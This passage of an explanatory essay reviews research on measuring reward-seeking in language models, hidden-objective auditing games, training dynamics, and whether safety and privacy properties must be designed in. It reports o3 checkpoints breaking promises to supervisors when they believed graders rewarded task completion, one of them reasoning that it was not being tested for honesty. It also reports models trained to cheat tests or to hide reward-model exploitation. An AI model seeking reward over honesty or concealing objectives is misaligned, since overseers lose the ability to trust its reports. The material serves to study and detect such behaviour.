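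The remedy was to keep moving the learners between separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then loses the 1 point itself, while a different learner gains the 2 points. With this change, the methods that had failed the test passed it. The remedy would work less well for a recommender whose users all talk to one another, because the copies would no longer be separate.

A failed unit test shows that a training method can exploit the incentive, but passing a two-move game is weak evidence about a large model. Later researchers tried to remove such incentives by design, using path-specific objectives and MONA. Meanwhile, testers found a way to run the waiter experiment on language models.

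### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a program that runs tests on its code. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception.

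The easiest way to change a model's beliefs about the grader is to describe the grader in the model's instructions, but models can recognize the manipulation. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and transcripts written as if the claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, so the model could not just copy the behavior.

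Teaching a model one new belief is not enough to show what it is after. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. An early version of the experiment had this problem. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and it adopted the style.

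The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is how often the first copy uses double marks minus how often the second does. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. The gap is negative for a model that sides with users and zero for one that ignores both. (For their main results, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds, because a habit that already appears 95% of the time can rise by only 5 points.)

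Models that behave identically can still respond differently to further training, so this experiment can distinguish models that no behavioral test could. But the experimenter has to be able to train the model, and outside testers often cannot.

### Results from four versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair, then had the copies write code in 14 settings.

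On average, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other parties grew between the early and late versions. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main settings and mixed in the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

They then used the method to test honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while the leadership insists on honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. In the late version, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second did so 9% of the time. In the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reversing the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 in the late version, compared with about 2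 in the early one. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing tasks did not make it less honest. The difference arose because the other copy became far more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because honesty comes up so often in both. The documents evidently change more than the one belief, and comparing the copies is meant to cancel out the effects that the two sets share.

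In one transcript from the late version, the model remembered that the leadership forbids breaking commitments and considered whether it was in a test of honesty. It decided that it wasn't, because the grade would depend on whether the code passed its tests, and it broke the promise. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

OpenAI never released these versions, so the results are not measurements of the o3 that people used. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends that developers look for reward-seeking during training and not only after deployment. By the time a model is deployed, it may have learned to do well on alignment tests for the same reason it does well on everything else, which is to get reward.

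### Whether the belief took hold

A small gap can mean that the model isn't inclined to follow the grader or that it didn't learn the documents well. Suppose one model remembers the documents in 30% of tasks and follows the grader whenever it does. Another remembers them in 60% of tasks and follows the grader in half of those. Both have a gap of 30 points, though the first is twice as likely to follow the grader when it remembers the documents. Højmark and colleagues report that recall was low in some settings, even after they adjusted training to improve it.

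The trend has the same problem, because the gap would also grow without any increase in reward-seeking if later versions of o3 were better at remembering documents. The flat results for the other parties do not rule this out, since a model indifferent between users and EU law would have a gap near zero however well it remembered. Højmark and colleagues checked this explanation and several others, including the longer reasoning of later versions, and judged that none of them accounted for the rise. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion depends more on those checks than on the control.

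The first known attempt to repeat the experiment on another model found no effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo may not seek reward, its training may have been too short or too narrow to make it do so, or it may not have learned what the documents said.

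Researchers can also intervene inside the model, which does not require it to believe anything. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the representation affected the model's behavior, if Anthropic identified it correctly.

### How training could spread reward-seeking

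Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to increase during reinforcement learning because a model can score higher on almost any task by working out what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model's outputs. The team reports that the framework held up across several training setups and models.

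The simplest such pressure is selection. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and the others earn 0.5, for an overall average of 0.56. If training made each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share that mentions the grader would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.56, or about 28.6%. In general, if a trait appears in a share p of answers, which earn a on average while the rest earn b, and the overall average is m, the share changes by

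p(1 − p)(a − b) / m.

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait as it is passed on. Real training programs do not adjust answers in exact proportion to reward, but the formula shows what makes a trait more or less common. A rare trait gains little at each step, so at a starting share of 1%, the same rewards would add only 0.6 percentage points.

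A trait can also spread without causing any reward. If answers that mention the grader also tend to be more thorough, and thoroughness earns the reward, mentions of the grader will become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation on recurring patterns of activity inside a language model while it learned to solve school math problems. A pattern's correlation with reward at the start tended to predict the direction of its change, but not the size.

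Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. *Physics of RL* works through a toy model of how this could happen. In each environment, the model being trained can either reason about reward or rely on skills specific to that environment, and reasoning about reward starts out rare but more successful.

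Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the skills specific to that environment get nearly all of the practice and may catch up with reasoning about reward, which then loses its advantage and stops spreading. If the attempts are divided evenly among 100 environments, each environment's specific skills get at most 100 attempts, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can build on its successes in all of them. In the toy model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to outcompete the specific skills.

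The prediction assumes that reward-seeking carries over between environments better than the alternatives do. Arithmetic and careful reading also carry over, and the more a model can rely on such skills, the less it gains from thinking about the grader. The o3 results fit the prediction but do not test it, since all four versions came from a single run. A proper test would involve training several models with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments, then comparing their gaps.

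### Planting a fault to see who finds it

As with privacy audits, developers can check such a test by trying it on a model with a known fault. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their method identified the right party every time. In the three other settings, though, it found that the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

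They attribute this to the model rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b had favored the grader to begin with and the training to please users had worked least well. This may be right, but a tester could explain away almost any miss this way, so it is safer to count this result as a miss. The method did better on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. For one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood's judgment that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

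Human investigators can be tested in the same way. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score chatbots, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it. The fourth failed to find it and could only talk to the model, without access to its parameters or training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model for others to practice on.

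Investigators' detection rate is the share of planted faults they find, and it determines how much a pass should reassure a developer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective. With a detection rate of 75%, the chance that the model has a hidden objective and still passes is 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%. If there are no false alarms, the chance that it is sound and passes is 90%. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is therefore 2.5/92.5, or about 2.7%.

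| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first two rates come from Anthropic, which reported later in 2025 that an AI investigator found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many attempts. A single attempt that found nothing would hardly change the developer's mind. Ten attempts would find the objective about 75% of the time if they were independent, but attempts by the same AI probably miss the same things.

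Three successes out of four also give only a rough estimate of the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. A pass could therefore leave the developer's 10% almost unchanged or reduce it almost to zero. A better exercise would use many more models, including some without faults, so that investigators could not assume there was something to find. It would also plant both weak and strong faults, to show how weak a fault can be before investigators start to miss it.

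Even a well-measured detection rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. An objective that arises by accident might be vaguer than one researchers deliberately trained in, and might leave no trace in the training data. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, since a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

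Testers also have to guess what the model might be after. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a focus on reward misses related motivations that are about as plausible. For example, a model might want developers to choose it for deployment, and care about its grader only when a good grade helps it get chosen. If it thought the leadership made that decision, it might side with the leadership against the grader, and the contrastive test would indicate that it was not seeking reward.

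## The argument that these properties must be designed in

Models can pick up aims that nobody intended, and investigators may not find them afterward. Some researchers conclude that developers should choose a process that rules out the problem from the start. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score.
2. Some safety properties depend on more than the outputs that training scores.
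3. Training therefore exerts no pressure toward those properties.
4. So a system has such a property only if someone chooses a process that provides it.

The hospital's two blood-pressure models fit this pattern. They give the same estimates, so they have the same loss, and the training rule doesn't favor the one that never used the patient's record. If the hospital wants that model, someone has to remove the record from the model's inputs.

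### Who makes the argument

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) counts an agent's action as safe if it does what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted, and is not controlled by an attacker. The usual tests record only whether a model refuses or complies, so they don't measure whether it stayed within its authority. The paper claims that when the user's intent and the limits of the agent's authority are missing from the input, no objective based on inputs and outputs can make the agent safe. Training can then teach it only behavior that tends to accompany safety, such as refusing requests that sound dangerous.

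That claim depends heavily on what the input leaves out. If the input lists the accounts an agent may delete, a training program can check each deletion against the list and penalize any that aren't on it. So developers can fix some of these cases by supplying the missing information. They can't fix the case of the hospital's models this way, because adding to the input doesn't change how a model was trained.

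Tegmark (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argues that the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. Tegmark also distinguishes a world that turns out to be safe from one that people have very good reason to believe is safe. The conclusion of the numbered argument is that undesigned systems lack certain properties. A more modest one would be that nobody has good reason to believe these systems have them.

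It is doubtful that a model will lack a property just because training exerts no pressure toward it, and a prominent design proposal relies on the opposite inference. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes never rewarding a predictor for the effects of its predictions, so that training exerts no direct pressure toward dangerous predictors. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger on many related questions at once, and the paper argues that such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could produce. If a disaster required 20 independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 occurring together would be one in 10²⁰.

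That figure assumes that the errors are independent, but one false belief about a chemical could produce all 20. The reasoning is sound but limited. Without pressure for or against a property, it appears as often as it would by chance, which could be almost never or almost always.

### The Bitter Lesson

Designing properties in may sound like the habit Sutton (2019) warned AI researchers against in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and Sutton finds a similar history in speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then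 progress levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper.

In all these cases researchers could measure success directly, for example by counting games won or words misheard. Sutton makes no claim about properties that such scores don't measure. Training the hospital's model a thousand times longer would not change the fact that the hospital trained it on the patient's record.

Sutton's essay recommends building in methods that can make discoveries, such as search and learning, and leaving out what people have already discovered. DP-SGD fits this advice fairly well, since clipping and noise contain no knowledge of blood pressure or grammar. A causal diagram of how posts change a user's opinions is much closer to what Sutton warned against, because a person has to write down in advance how part of the world works.

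The lesson does raise a practical problem. If a guarantee reduces performance, and more computation does little to recover the loss, as with private training, developers who skip the guarantee will pull ahead. *The Sweet Lesson* concludes that safety methods should improve with more computation. One of its examples is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. A longer debate should make developers more confident that they are rewarding honesty. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that, under idealized assumptions, some debate rules provably favor the truth. In this approach, people still design the rules, and theorists study whether those rules would be safe with unlimited computation. Experimenters then check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions.

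*A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* proposes relying on large-scale training data and argues that anyone with a more complicated proposal should explain why this wouldn't be enough. That is a fair demand when the goal is, say, a model that refuses to help build weapons. But this approach isn't enough for privacy, because better examples of good behavior do not limit how much a model reveals about the people in its training data.

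### Properties nobody planned

Researchers used Q-learning for decades before anyone proved that it is safely interruptible. Its inventor wanted a rule that could learn the best behavior while the agent behaved differently, and safe interruptibility was a byproduct.

Ordinary gradient descent also provides some privacy by accident. It takes the records in random order and usually starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested whether this randomness could hide a single record. They trained models with many random seeds on four datasets and on versions of each dataset that differed in one record. Changing the seed almost always moved the parameters further than changing the record did.

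To convert this into a value of ε, they treated the spread of the final parameters as if it were Gaussian noise that somebody had added on purpose. They used the formula

ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ/σ,

where Δ is the furthest one record can move the parameters and σ is the standard deviation of the spread. They set δ to one over the square of the number of records. With 10,000 records, δ is 10⁻⁸ and the square root is about 6.1, so if a record can move the parameters by half of σ, ε is about 3.

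For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, ε was between 3.95 and 23.10 with Δ taken from a theorem, and between 1.25 and 4.22 with Δ set to the largest observed change. For neural networks, ε was above 40.

The theorem behind the formula covers only values of ε below 1, and all of these figures are higher, so even the ε of 1.25, which would be impressive if proven, has no proof behind it. Hyland and Tople treat such values as a way to compare Δ with σ. The figures also apply only to particular datasets, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, and a more unusual record might move the parameters further than any they tried.

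The Gaussian assumption can also hide a leak. Suppose the one-number model starts at 120 and takes one step of size 0.1 for each patient, in random order. With readings of 130 and 140, it ends at 125.2 or 125.6. If a third patient has a reading of 150, it ends between 129.0 and 130.5. Whatever the order, an attacker who knows the first two readings can tell from the final number whether the third patient was included. With thousands of patients, the two ranges would overlap, but most exact final values would still be possible with only one of the two datasets.

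So a system can have all or part of a safety property that nobody chose. People still needed a proof to learn that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. For gradient descent, the measurements give a reason to expect some privacy, but they don't put a limit on how much privacy a patient could lose.

### Training against an audit

If training improves whatever it scores, a developer could try scoring the property itself. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) did this for privacy in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*. They trained a classifier alongside an attacker, a second network that looked at the classifier's predictions and guessed whether a record had been in the training data, which is called membership inference. In each round, the attacker trained for several steps, and then the classifier took a step to reduce both its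 errors and the attacker's success.

On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, the attacker's accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 67.6% against an ordinary classifier. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, it was 51% instead of 63%. Random guessing gets 50%. The classifiers lost about 4% in accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues claimed that this guaranteed privacy, because the classifier had trained against the strongest possible attack. The attacker in their equations is the strongest possible, but the one in their experiments was a single network trained for a limited time.

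*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) tested the defense again with simpler attacks. One of these just checks whether the classifier's confidence in the right answer exceeds a threshold set separately for each class. The attacks reached 59.5% accuracy on the shopping records (Purchase100) and 58.6% on the hospital records (Texas100). The attacker's advantage over guessing was therefore about six times the original figure on the shopping records and nearly nine times on the hospital records. Song and Mittal also found that the defense worked no better than early stopping, an ordinary technique that ends training before a model memorizes too much.

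Even a perfect attacker would not have made the score a guarantee, because it is an average over many records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd defense called "name and shame", which outputs only whether one particular person was in the training data. That person has no privacy, but in a test on 50,000 people, the attacker's detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most one in 50,000.

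Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues ran an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers that, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, identified about 4% of the training images overall but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. They used 20,000 models to measure this. They then tested five defenses with attacks adapted to each one and aimed at the kinds of record most at risk, and found about ten times the leakage that standard tests had suggested.

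A model can do better on an audit by revealing less information or by revealing it in ways the audit misses, and training rewards both equally. The audited ε that Modi and colleagues proposed as a target has the same weakness, and they say that a low value does not formally guarantee protection against all attacks.

### Testing the process in many simulated worlds

A single training run scores outputs, but developers also choose among training processes and can do so based on how those processes perform. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the program that produces models instead of testing one model.

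The tester would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. In each environment, the tester would run the training process from the beginning to produce a model, then continue the simulation long enough to reveal the consequences. A short program would decide whether the result counted as a failure, such as unfair treatment of some group, or an AI taking control, which nobody could safely test in the real world.

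If the environments are independent draws from some distribution, the rule of three applies, so 300 successes with no failures suggest a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 suggest a rate below about 0.1%. Each success requires a complete training run and its own simulated world, and Kalai concedes that the method is expensive. Showing that the chance of a catastrophe is acceptably small would take a great many runs.

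The guarantee covers only further draws from the same distribution, and the real world is not one of them. Kalai acknowledges that the designers have to look for a distribution from which the real world would be a plausible draw. If none of the simulated people ever lied to an AI, a process could succeed in all 3,000 environments and still produce a model that fails the first time a real person lies to it. A wide variety of rough simulations still seems better than a single detailed one, because an error in one would not spoil the others.

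Developers could probably afford hundreds of runs only with small models, so the real run would produce a more capable model than any they had tested. They would also need new environments for the final test if they revised the process after each failure. Otherwise, they would again be training against an audit.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a similar guarantee for finished models, obtained by sampling requirements instead of environments. A requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations, and the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how much its driving differs from ordinary human driving, and another might limit how often it crashes in hazardous situations. A car that fails the second requirement cannot make up for it by driving more like a person than the first requires.

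Developers train on some requirements and test on new ones. The score for each requirement is the square of the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the limit, with losses and limits between 0 and 1. To estimate how much worse the average score is on new requirements than on the training ones, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, the basic method takes about 3,500 new requirements with ten examples each, plus the same number of examples from the training requirements. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model.

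The result is only as good as the requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions is an open challenge. Their method also judges a finished model by its behavior, so the hospital could not use it to find out whose records a model had used. Kalai's method could test claims about the process, but it would almost certainly miss a privacy leak that occurs in one run out of a million.

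### When an AI finds the design

The argument requires someone to choose the process, but not necessarily a person. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from people. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses about 29,500 smaller theorems.

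Researchers already use the same kind of checking for privacy. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (Fitzsimons, 2026) describes a new way to publish many averages from one private database under pure differential privacy (δ = 0). Making the worst error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many people, compared with about 1,000 times as many under the best earlier general bound. The proof assistant Lean has checked both the privacy guarantee and the error bound. The result is theoretical for now because the calculation could be too large to run.

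*Theory Under Construction* (Young and Bjørner, 2026) describes a system in which language models write research software and the theory behind it. One of its products is a tool that looks for bugs in Python programs. To show that a warning is a false alarm, the tool constructs a small mathematical argument that the code is safe and has a separate program, called a solver, confirm it. Independent checks matter because the language models' own claims are unreliable. Young and Bjørner found that a model might invent a number in a draft and then treat it as a fact in later steps. The system therefore checks the paper and documentation against the code whenever either changes.

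A search that keeps only designs with valid proofs also selects for the property. The attacker network in the privacy experiments stood in for all possible attackers, and a classifier could learn to fool it. With a sound proof checker, however, a design passes only if the theorem about it is true.

Somebody still has to decide which theorem to prove. An AI could correctly prove that a training process protects each individual message when the customers wanted protection for everything they had written, taken together. The AI might also suggest the better definition, but the people who rely on the guarantee would have to understand what it covers.

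### What is left of the argument

These properties do not have to be designed in, since Q-learning had one by luck and a search could find others without a human designer. The argument still supports a narrower claim: when a property depends on more than the outputs that training scores, good scores are not enough reason to believe that a system has it. Anyone who wants to rely on the property needs evidence about the process, such as a proof, an inspection of the code or a large number of repeated runs. Repeated runs do not work for very rare events or for a property that has to hold for every possible dataset. Those cases need a proof, and a process is much more likely to have a usable proof if whoever chose it was looking for one.

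The best reply is that people seldom need this kind of certainty. A proof about privacy also rests on assumptions, for example that each record belongs to a different person, and only observation can support them. Patients face only the attackers who exist, and a defense can work well against those even when the theorem is useless. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, with so little noise that its provable guarantee was meaningless. In their measurements, it still protected the most exposed records better than all five other defenses. A hospital could reasonably prefer a model with measured protection and accurate estimates to one with a provable ε of 8 and much worse estimates.

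This reply is convincing when failures are common enough to measure and mild enough to fix afterward. It is much less convincing when developers will run a training process once, at a larger scale than any test, and nobody could undo the damage from a failure.
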